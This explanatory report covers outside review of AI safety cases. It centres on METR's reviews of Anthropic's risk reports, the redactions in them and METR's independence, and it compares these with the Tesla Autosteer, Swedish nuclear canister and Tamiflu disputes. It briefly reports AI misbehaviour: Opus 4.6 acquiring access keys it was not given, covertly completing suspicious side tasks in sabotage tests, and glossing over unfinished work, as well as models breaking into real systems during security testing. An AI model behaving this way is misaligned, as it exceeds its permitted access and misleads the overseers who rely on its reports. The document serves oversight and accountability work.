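To verify the other answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, and Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. One interview provides only limited verification of such a long checklist. METR was also unable to verify directly the estimates it received of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. So in 2025 METR's access often consisted of statements from Anthropic, which are weaker evidence than the records themselves.

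Internal information had a mixed effect in the Opus 4.6 review. Anthropic had reported with concern that the model was significantly better than its predecessors at finishing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so. It then told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

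METR's reaction was reasonable. An error in one test is some reason to doubt the care taken with the others, especially when the same company built and ran them. This error made the model look more dangerous, but an error elsewhere could just as easily make a model look safe. A developer that tells a reviewer about such a flaw in confidence should explain what went wrong and which other tests share the same methods or software. Otherwise, the reviewer will have to doubt all the tests.

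Some of the private information counted against Anthropic more directly. Anthropic's report had relied partly on Opus 4.6's similarity to Opus 4.5, whose behaviour the company already knew. After learning how the training had changed and running its own tests, METR thought the differences were plausibly large enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Anthropic also shared further details of Opus 4.6's tendency to acquire access keys for software services, a behaviour with no clear source. Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering this, though outsiders can't tell what it chose not to share.

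Preparing material for a reviewer can itself reveal problems. In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

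### Why the falling counts prove little

The counts fell from 17 and six to nine and three, or from 23 to 12 in total, but this doesn't show that access settles about half of a reviewer's objections. METR points out that some of the issues in the final version were not in the earlier one. At least 11 of the original issues must therefore have gone, plus one more for each new issue, and METR doesn't give the number of new ones.

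Anthropic was also rewriting the document while METR was learning more. An objection can disappear because the reviewer now knows the claim is true, or because the developer has deleted or softened the claim.

The March 2026 figures separate the effect of revision from the effect of access a little better, because METR published its review of the February 11 draft alongside its review of the March 3 draft. METR dropped two significant and six minor issues in response to Anthropic's revisions. The first significant issue was that Anthropic's argument about where dangerous goals might come from dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, although they could also arise at other stages of training. The second was that Anthropic should say more clearly what a model would have to be able to do to commit sabotage, ideally in a form that a test could refute. Anyone with the document could have made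 either objection, so these eight removals are evidence mostly of the value of rewriting rather than the value of access.

A reviewer can also drop an issue but keep the observation behind it. One of the six minor issues was that Opus 4.6 often seems to talk itself into accepting unfinished work, describing a problem as "directionally correct" or unlikely to matter. METR removed the issue from its list, but the appendix of the updated review still includes the same observation as an example of misaligned behaviour.

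The counts have other weaknesses that a footnote couldn't fix. The reviewers decide what counts as a separate issue, and they rate the severity themselves. The same people did the earlier and later counts, knowing what Anthropic had done in between. To measure the effect of access, somebody would have to give the same report to two comparable teams, one with the internal data and one without, and compare what they found.

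The overall verdict is a better measure of the effect of seeing internal data, and in these two reviews it hardly changed. METR agreed both times that the risk was low. In March it wrote that the redacted information had not greatly influenced its conclusions, and that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research relied on a staff survey, and METR's review of it also ended in agreement for reasons largely outside the report.

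### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August 2026 report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz sums up the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. Reviewers who see only the report can assess its argument, much as outside critics do from public documents, but they have to take most of its facts on trust.

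METR had much more access for the chapter on automated research. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic let it examine internal data and talk to staff. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the material included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, staff numbers, the volume of code written and the amount spent on running AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic declined a small number of requests. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

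METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had set that threshold itself. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its own AI development. If a company thinks it will reach such a threshold later than it does, it may also put its precautions in place too late.

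Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two, but the private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

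The public version expressed more confidence than its authors had. Only someone with both texts could raise this objection, so it is the clearest example in METR's reviews of why reviewers need access. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Although comparing the texts didn't take 11 weeks, METR needed the data to judge which was closer to the truth.

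Anthropic could have published the doubt while keeping its methods secret. Rivals would learn very little from hearing that a factor just under two might be just over two, especially when the company has already said that it is below two. A developer preparing a public version of a safety case should check that it keeps every qualification in the private version.

### How large is the speed-up?

METR's main public evidence is an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, by this index, Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published lower figures shortly before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says the figures differ because it also counted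 new models that Anthropic had not released.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | Gives only a lower bound |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Leaves out the newest internal models |
| METR's main analysis of the test index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models |
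| The same index under other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks varies | 1.1 to 2.9 | METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 | A true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Staff polls on the company's internal chat | About 12 | Measures people's own productivity, by their own account |

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run to finish.

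The range from 1.1 to 2.9 deserves more attention because its low end implies almost no acceleration. METR's judgement of "about 2" therefore relies on other evidence, much of it not public, and its team was not unanimous. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on research as a whole. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison.

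Whether a factor of 1.9 crosses the threshold depends partly on how one reads the rule. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the August report, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. If only that part counts, the extra 0.9 shrinks to about 0.7 and the factor to about 1.7, which is short of a doubling. But METR measured against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers presumably already had some help from AI. If that help made them 15% faster, the factor over an unassisted rate would be about 2.0. The 80% is imprecise and the 15% is only an illustration, so METR's word "plausible" seems about right for July.

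By October the case that the threshold had been crossed was probably stronger, because METR thought AI's share of the acceleration had been growing. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that, based on her reading of their report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold appears to have been crossed already.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, responded the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also said AI was speeding up the company's research, but it was hard to say exactly how much. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. He promised a report in the coming weeks on the speed of progress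 and where Anthropic stood against its policy, along with new security measures.

By November 24, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) was pointing its audience to a TechCrunch story under the headline that Anthropic "warns that it's very close to RSI capability". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. That stage is more advanced than a doubling of the pace with people still in charge, so a company that thinks it is very close to RSI will find it hard to argue that its early warning is still to come.

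### What the public pays for a reviewer's access

Anthropic let METR see the data on condition that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, which they did. It submitted a full report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

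Earlier reviews had cost the public much less:

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions, one staff interview | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and a general veto | Detail in one minor issue, which METR reworded |
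| August report, misalignment chapter, October 2026 | The internal report only | Redaction and a veto | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data, about 15 interviews | Redaction of anything non-public | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The last row differs from the others because METR had evidence that mattered both to its conclusions and to Anthropic's competitors. In the earlier reviews, most of what METR relied on was public or harmless to disclose. The same was largely true of METR's early 2026 risk assessment at four companies, where METR could say that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Deeper access may well continue to produce findings that are better supported but harder for others to check.

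The redactions affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. The doubling of the pace has some public support, because the index is in the report and others can argue about how to read it. The 80% share for AI has much less, because, as Rodriguez notes, Anthropic cut most of the reasoning behind it. METR also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. METR said its understanding of them had changed several times during the work and that it wasn't confident in the result, but readers can't find out what caused each change.

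METR shares little of its argument for those last two conclusions, and acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The argument is plausible for the details of training methods. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because a redaction can hide facts that would embarrass the company as well as facts that would help a competitor, and the public can't tell which it hides. Brinsa observes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

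In the pilot review, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's own risk report. METR judged their scope, the reasons given for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any hid something material to its disagreements. It found them reasonable. The only redactions material to its assessment concerned how far Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models, and at METR's suggestion Anthropic added a sentence to the public report describing the kind of estimate it had shared. METR was slightly more critical in March 2026, when it thought that Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside and that the reason given for another redaction was incomplete.

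A developer can offer this kind of comment even when it can't share the evidence. It is most useful when the reviewer is free to say that a particular cut was unjustified. For the 2026 assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

### Is METR independent enough?

If the public has to trust METR, its ties to the companies matter. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But METR discloses on its site that it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and that these companies have also given it access to models and tokens, which in effect gives it free use of their products. METR uses this access for research and engineering as well as for the evaluations.

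The case against METR's independence starts with its free use of the best models, which is worth a good deal of money to a research organisation. Access matters even more, because METR can't do this kind of work without it and a company can decline to invite METR back. METR's staff would understand this without any threat from Anthropic. Until late 2026, Anthropic could also veto the reviews. In all five reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments described here, METR ultimately agreed that the risk was low.

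That last fact is weaker evidence than it looks, since an honest reviewer would also have agreed all five times if the risk was low each time. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are more informative, because a reviewer that mainly wanted to stay welcome would have chosen milder ones. METR reported that the company's first answer about training pressure was wrong, that one of its experiments was flawed, that its February argument did not support its conclusion and that its August report understated the speed-up.

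METR's willingness to publish the finding about the speed-up shows less independence than its willingness to publish the other three, though. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month, and "improving twice as fast as a year ago" is attractive to investors, even if it is alarming in a safety review.

METR's reviewers have also been open about their terms. In the pilot, they wrote that they understood Anthropic's review of their text as a check for leaks, and that they changed no conclusions because of it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported minor changes to wording and method after Anthropic's comments, but none to their conclusions. These statements are reassuring if true, but they come from the people whose independence is in question. An outsider could test them only by comparing the drafts. METR publishes some successive versions, but not those from before Anthropic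 commented on the final text.

In March 2026, METR said it wanted developers to keep the right to make redactions but lose their general veto. The arrangement Anthropic announced in October for METR's embedded staff does this, and also lets METR dispute redactions in public. It came too late for either review of the August report. If it had applied to the acceleration assessment, METR could have told readers which of the cuts it considered unjustified.

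OpenAI's November 2026 agreements are tighter in at least one respect, because they restrict what Apollo Research may publish from its conversations with employees. METR learned much of what it did at Anthropic by talking to people. One researcher, for example, said that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Under a similar rule, METR would have needed Anthropic's signature or a second source before publishing that remark.

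Neither company's terms let anyone else repeat the reviewer's work. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he would like legislators to read the full report. Less drastically, Anthropic could show the same evidence to a second reviewer that it did not choose and that receives nothing from it. If that reviewer reached the same figure without having seen METR's, the public would have much better grounds for believing it, and Anthropic would not have to publish anything more.

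## Disputes in other industries where outsiders later obtained the data

Hardly any dispute over an AI safety case has been settled, so nobody can yet tell how often the critics are right. But in other industries, critics challenged claims about a car's steering software, a nuclear waste store and a flu drug, and better data became available years later.

### Tesla's Autosteer

In May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated and found no defect. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), added that the crash rate of Teslas had dropped "by almost 40 percent" after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. NHTSA calculated this figure from Tesla's records of mileage and airbag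 deployments.

Critics had only the report, but they could still raise several objections. According to a footnote, the rates covered all miles driven, whether or not Autopilot was on. Randy Whitfield, who runs the small statistics firm Quality Control Systems, told Safety Research & Strategies (2017) that NHTSA had published neither the number of crashes nor the number of miles, so nobody could calculate whether chance might explain the drop. In *NHTSA’s Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, Niedermeyer (2019) recalls objecting early on that the comparison did not seem to account for automatic emergency braking, which Tesla had introduced separately.

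In *Tesla's Fatal Crash* (2018), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith asked whether the 40% drop in crashes was believable. Smith assumed that drivers used Autopilot for half their miles, and acknowledged that this was a guess. Crashes would then have to fall by 80% while Autopilot was on to produce a 40% drop overall. But about 20% of vehicles in reported crashes are struck from behind, which Autopilot could rarely prevent, so it would have to prevent nearly every other kind of crash.

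These were good undercutting objections, but the worst fault was in a spreadsheet that none of the critics had seen. Whitfield's firm asked for the data in February 2017 and sued in June. NHTSA refused to release it, saying disclosure was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court ruled against the agency, the government released the data on November 27, 2018, 641 days after the request.

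Quality Control Systems' *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) explains what was wrong with the mileage data. NHTSA had asked for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last known mileage before installation and the first known mileage after it. Often the two didn't match, or at least one was blank.

| Mileage readings around installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before, and miles counted | Airbag crashes after, and miles counted |
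|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical readings | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| No readings; NHTSA assumed the car was sold with Autosteer | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |
| Two readings with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| Only the later reading | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
| All cars, including 135 oddities | 43,781 | 86 in 64.8 million | 192 in 235.9 million |

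The bottom row gives NHTSA's result, a 39% fall from 1.33 crashes per million miles before to 0.81 after. But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes have no matching mileage. Leaving out those 18 and changing nothing else reduces the fall to 22%.

For the cars with a gap between the two readings, NHTSA ignored the miles driven in that gap, about 59 million in all. After installation, the crash rate of these cars rose by about 60% if the owners drove all those miles beforehand, but fell by 77% if they drove them all afterwards.

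Only the 5,714 cars in the first row had complete records, and their crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Replacing "Autosteer cuts crashes by 40%" with "Autosteer raises them by 59%" would be a mistake, because with so few crashes the true change could plausibly be anything from a 4% rise to more than a doubling. Quality Control Systems also declined to vouch for the data, because in its own model of these cars, driving further made an airbag crash less likely.

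Two other analyses tried to use more of the records. Hackaday's *Does Tesla's Autosteer Make Cars Less Safe* (2019) added the cars apparently sold with Autosteer and reported a 37% rise in the crash rate, though the published counts give about 33%. Bishop (2019), in *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*, estimated the missing miles from the crash rate of the cars with complete records. He calculated about 0.93 crashes per million miles after installation, while his estimates for the rate before installation went up to 0.90, and he concluded that Autosteer made little or no difference. The data NHTSA used were not enough to establish whether Autosteer made the cars safer or less safe.

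Electrek's *Claim that Tesla’s crash rate dropped with Autopilot contested, Tesla responds* includes Tesla's full reply. Tesla objected that the critics had dismissed all but 5,714 cars and that their analysis covered only about 1% of the miles Teslas had by then driven on Autopilot. It repeated that NHTSA had found no defect and said its newer data showed fewer accidents among drivers using Autopilot.

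The first point doesn't answer the critics, who were objecting to gaps in the other records. The second is true, but it counts just as much against the 40% figure, which came from the same old data. The newer data might have supported a new claim. According to Insurance Journal (2019), Tesla reported one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.6 million without it. But Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of road.

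Tesla kept using the 40% figure while the lawsuit continued, including in March 2018, after another driver had died with Autopilot on. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that in May NHTSA called its comparison "cursory" and said that it "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". Hackaday wrote that the agency later retracted the claim, but when the critics' report came out in February 2019, NHTSA said only that it was reviewing the report.

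NHTSA was in much the same position as METR is when reviewing Anthropic's internal data. NHTSA had the records but still miscalculated. The error came to light because someone whom neither Tesla nor NHTSA had chosen repeated the calculation.

Autopilot later turned out to have a different safety defect. Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot in December 2023, and NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) concluded that the system had not kept drivers attentive enough. It also points out another weakness in any crash rate based on airbag deployments, which occur in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

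### Copper canisters in Sweden

Sweden plans to bury about 12,000 tonnes of nuclear waste roughly 470 metres down in the rock at Forsmark, in 6,000 canisters that each have a copper shell 50 millimetres thick and are surrounded by clay. The developer, SKB, has to show that the yearly risk of harm to a representative person in the most exposed group will stay below one in a million, with the first 100,000 years as the main test. Copper hardly corrodes in oxygen-free water, according to textbook chemistry, and SKB expects those conditions underground.

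In 2007, researchers at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, disputed the accepted chemistry of how copper corrodes in water. When copper reacts with water it releases hydrogen, and the reaction stops once the hydrogen reaches a certain pressure. The textbook figure is about a billionth of a bar, but the KTH experiments suggested about a thousandth, a million times higher. If so, copper could keep corroding for much longer wherever the hydrogen could escape.

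These critics could run their own experiments, so they didn't have to wait for SKB's files. But laboratory results could not show how much copper would corrode at Forsmark, because that also depends on how quickly hydrogen and other substances move through the clay and rock.

Other laboratories then looked for the unknown corrosion product that was supposed to explain the high pressure. SKB's evidence later included experiments at Uppsala. Strömberg, Calota and colleagues (2023), who work for the Swedish radiation regulator, report in *Assessment of canister degradation for the encapsulation of spent nuclear fuel* that nobody had isolated and identified the product. The regulator judged this form of corrosion highly unlikely to matter.

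SKB had applied for its licence in 2011. The Land and Environment Court (2018), advising the government, accepted the site, the rock and the clay but found the evidence on the canister insufficient. It listed five unresolved problems: corrosion in oxygen-free water, two kinds of localised corrosion by sulphide, hydrogen making the copper brittle, and the effect of radiation on the last three. The court found that the uncertainty was considerable, that SKB's safety analysis had not taken it into account, and that the burden of proof was on SKB. It did not rule that the KTH researchers were right. It also found that SKB could not rely on research it planned to do after the decision.

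SKB stood by its conclusion but submitted around twenty new reports and papers. *Supplementary information on canister integrity issues* (Hedin, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) first argued that the textbook chemistry was correct. It then calculated that, even if the chemistry was wrong and the critics' own data were used, the canisters would lose only about one millimetre of copper in a million years.

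That second argument is more useful because a reader can accept it without deciding who is right about the chemistry. The critics had attacked a sub-claim, and SKB answered that the top-level claim would hold without it.

The extra work also produced an unwelcome result for SKB, whose staff could not rule out that sulphide might eat small pits into the copper if groundwater had worn away the clay. When they included this pitting in the risk calculation, the risk stayed at about a tenth of the limit. They also calculated that if every canister failed very early, the risk would be roughly at the limit. That estimate seems to depend heavily on the model, since Strömberg and colleagues show older calculations of a similar case with peak doses close to natural background radiation, far above what the limit allows.

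In a field test, SKB left copper in hot clay underground for 20 years, and critics attributed the corrosion it found to the reaction with oxygen-free water. If they were right, this copper should have corroded much more than copper left for only a few years. The regulator found similar amounts of corrosion in both, which suggests that most of it happened early, while some oxygen remained. The test also gave reasonably convincing evidence that sulphide corrosion had begun in one part of the experiment.

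The government approved the repository in January 2022, about fifteen years after the KTH paper and four years after the court's opinion. The court has since granted the permit, according to GPS Daily's *Swedish court grants permit to build nuclear waste burial site*. SKB never withdrew its claim that the repository would be safe, but it could not bury any fuel during its dispute, whereas Teslas with Autosteer were on the road throughout the dispute about Autosteer.

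The critics therefore seem to have been wrong about the danger, though no experiment can run for 100,000 years to confirm this. But they were right that SKB's analysis omitted uncertainties it should have included. If SKB had dismissed the critics in 2018 because their chemistry was probably mistaken, it would not have met the court's condition.

### Roche and Tamiflu

Roche, the Swiss drug company, said that its flu drug Tamiflu reduced complications and hospital admissions. The main evidence was a 2003 analysis by Kaiser and colleagues, which pooled ten Roche-sponsored trials. It reported that the drug cut hospital admissions from 1.7% to 0.7% among patients with confirmed flu. Governments stockpiled Tamiflu in case of a pandemic, and Britain alone spent £424 million on it.

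Researchers had published only two of the ten trials in full, but the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, had relied on the pooled analysis in an earlier review. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed this out to the reviewers, who then found that they couldn't check the result. They could conclude from public documents that the evidence was unavailable, but not that the drug failed to prevent admissions.

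The one public sign of trouble was that Tamiflu's American label said the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications of flu, while Roche was telling others that it reduced complications. A critic who compared the two could have asked what the American regulator had seen.

Roche first offered data under a confidentiality agreement, which the reviewers did not sign. In December 2009 they published a review that excluded the eight unpublished trials. Roche promised to release full reports, but for more than three years it handed over only parts of them. The European drug regulator released some more, and Roche supplied the full reports in 2013. In the meantime, Roche kept selling Tamiflu and governments kept their stockpiles.

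The full reports run to thousands of pages and describe methods and side effects that a journal article leaves out. Jefferson and colleagues used them in an April 2014 review to analyse 20 trials of Tamiflu. In adults, the drug shortened the time until symptoms eased from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It appeared to reduce pneumonia, but mostly where nobody had verified the diagnosis, and the effect was not significant in trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. It also made more people feel sick or vomit.

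Roche rejected the review's conclusions, and the dispute continued even though outsiders now had the data. In 2015, Dobson and colleagues analysed individual patients' records and, contrary to the review, found fewer hospital admissions among patients who took the drug (0.6%) than among those who did not (1.7%). Their funding came from a Roche grant to a foundation.

Much of the disagreement is about which patients to count. Dobson and colleagues counted only those with confirmed flu, on the reasonable ground that a flu drug cannot help anyone else. The Cochrane reviewers counted everyone given the drug or the placebo. They argued that Tamiflu may weaken the antibody response that doctors relied on to confirm infection. If it does, some treated patients who had flu would be left out of the confirmed group, making the comparison unfair.

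Later evidence favours the critics on hospital admissions. Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 trials in 2023 and found no significant reduction, even among outpatients with confirmed flu, though admissions were too rare in those trials to rule out a modest benefit. Roche's claim about symptoms is much better supported, so "Tamiflu doesn't work" would be a poor summary of the reviewers' findings.

### Why these cases give no rate

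In all three disputes, the critics were right that the evidence offered at the time did not establish the claim. They were probably also right that the claim about Tamiflu and hospital admissions was false, but probably wrong that the claim about the copper canisters was. The Autosteer data cannot settle whether the claim about Autosteer was false.

Even if the critics had clearly been right in all three disputes, that would be weak evidence about how often critics are right. Critics who were right only 37% of the time would still be right in three disputes out of three about once in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). That calculation also assumes that the disputes were picked at random, but these are well known because the critics persisted for years and had something striking to report at the end. As with published reviews of safety cases, critics who found nothing wrong are mostly missing, and so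 are those who ran out of money for the lawsuit.

Critics may have been right more or less often than the known cases suggest, because the missing cases could include both wrong objections that were abandoned and sound ones that nobody had the resources to pursue. To estimate the rate, someone would have to list every objection of a certain kind before the outcomes were known and follow all of them, including the dull ones.

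AI developers also replace their models faster than these industries change their products, which affects what developers can borrow from them. A copper canister stays the same during a dispute, but Tesla had already changed Autopilot's hardware in October 2016, three months before NHTSA published its figure. If outsiders need two years to obtain the data about an AI model, as they did with Autosteer, they will probably be checking a claim about a model that hardly anyone still uses.

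## When a law or the developer's own rules require a claim to be reopened

SKB did its extra work on copper corrosion after a court found its evidence insufficient. Before an AI developer weighs its options for responding to a serious objection, it should check whether it is already required to act. Four sets of public rules matter most.

| Rules | In force | Can an outside critique trigger a duty? | What the developer must then do |
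|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Yes, if it gives reasonable grounds to think the safety justification has been materially undermined | Reassess the risk and update its report to the regulator |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Not directly, but it can make a claim unreasonable to repeat | Stop making a false or misleading claim |
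| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not directly | Nothing specific to the critique; it must still follow its published framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Not directly, though an auditor could take it up | Nothing specific to the critique; if it changes its framework materially, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days |

### The European code

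Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and include requesting information, getting access to a model and recalling it.

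The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. For each such model, the company gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. In it, the company has to justify its judgement that the model's risks are acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must update the report if it later has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. Such grounds include that one of the listed conditions has come true, that a serious incident has occurred, or that the tests don't predict how the model behaves in real use.

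An outsider's critique can supply that last ground. If M were covered, the researcher's point about the missing employees would be a good candidate, because it gives a reason to think the test is weak evidence about real hospitals. Her question about what "unacceptably" means probably would not be enough. The company first judges what counts as "material", but the AI Office can disagree. The update goes to the AI Office, so the critic may never see it.

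The code also requires companies to have independent external evaluators test the model. A company can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Model Report must include any reports the evaluators make available, so their criticisms reach the regulator even if the company disagrees with them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the duty to update, but its examples of when to do so are a change in the model's capabilities, a change in how people use it, and a serious incident. It doesn't mention finding out that a test was unsound. The examples are only illustrations, so OpenAI still has the duty in that case, but a critic of a test would do better to cite the code than OpenAI's summary of it.

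OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if their capabilities have not materially changed. That exception works poorly for critics, since an objection can refute the safety argument for a model that hasn't changed.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bars developers from making “any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk” from their models, or about how they manage that risk. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes an exception for statements “made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances”. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this exception among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

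To use the exception, a developer must have acted both in good faith and reasonably. Suppose the company behind M published a claim that M could not help anyone disable a whole country's hospitals. The company believed the claim at the time, and its test looked sound. Then the researcher points out that the records server was switched off. If the company repeats the claim a month later without having checked the server, it may still be sincere, but it will struggle to show that it was reasonable.

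SB 53 doesn't oblige the company to answer her, but her letter changes the company's legal position, so the company should record when it received the letter. It is less clear whether leaving the old claim on a website counts as repeating it. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, so M's claim about a hospital break-in may fall outside it.

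The law also does not require developers to make a dangerous model safer. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI, an advocacy group, objects that a company can identify a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it, and that nobody verifies whether companies keep their commitments.

New York's RAISE Act likewise requires companies to publish a framework and follow it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives the Act's deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours. Even an alarming critique is not an incident, so the deadline doesn't apply to it. But if a critic demonstrates a flaw by using the model to break into a system, the company should check whether it has an incident to report.

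Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says they begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Each year, an independent third party will check whether the company complies with the law's framework requirements. An auditor who has read a critique alleging that the company skipped a promised test would have good reason to look for the test. Criticism of the test's design may fall outside the audit if the framework never promised a well-designed test. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

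A critic who thinks a company has broken one of these laws can tell the state's attorney general but usually can't sue. According to Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits. In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, but employees who report problems can sue over retaliation.

California has also begun to regulate auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, two laws from September 2026 require AI auditors to register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, though an audit can help limit their legal liability.

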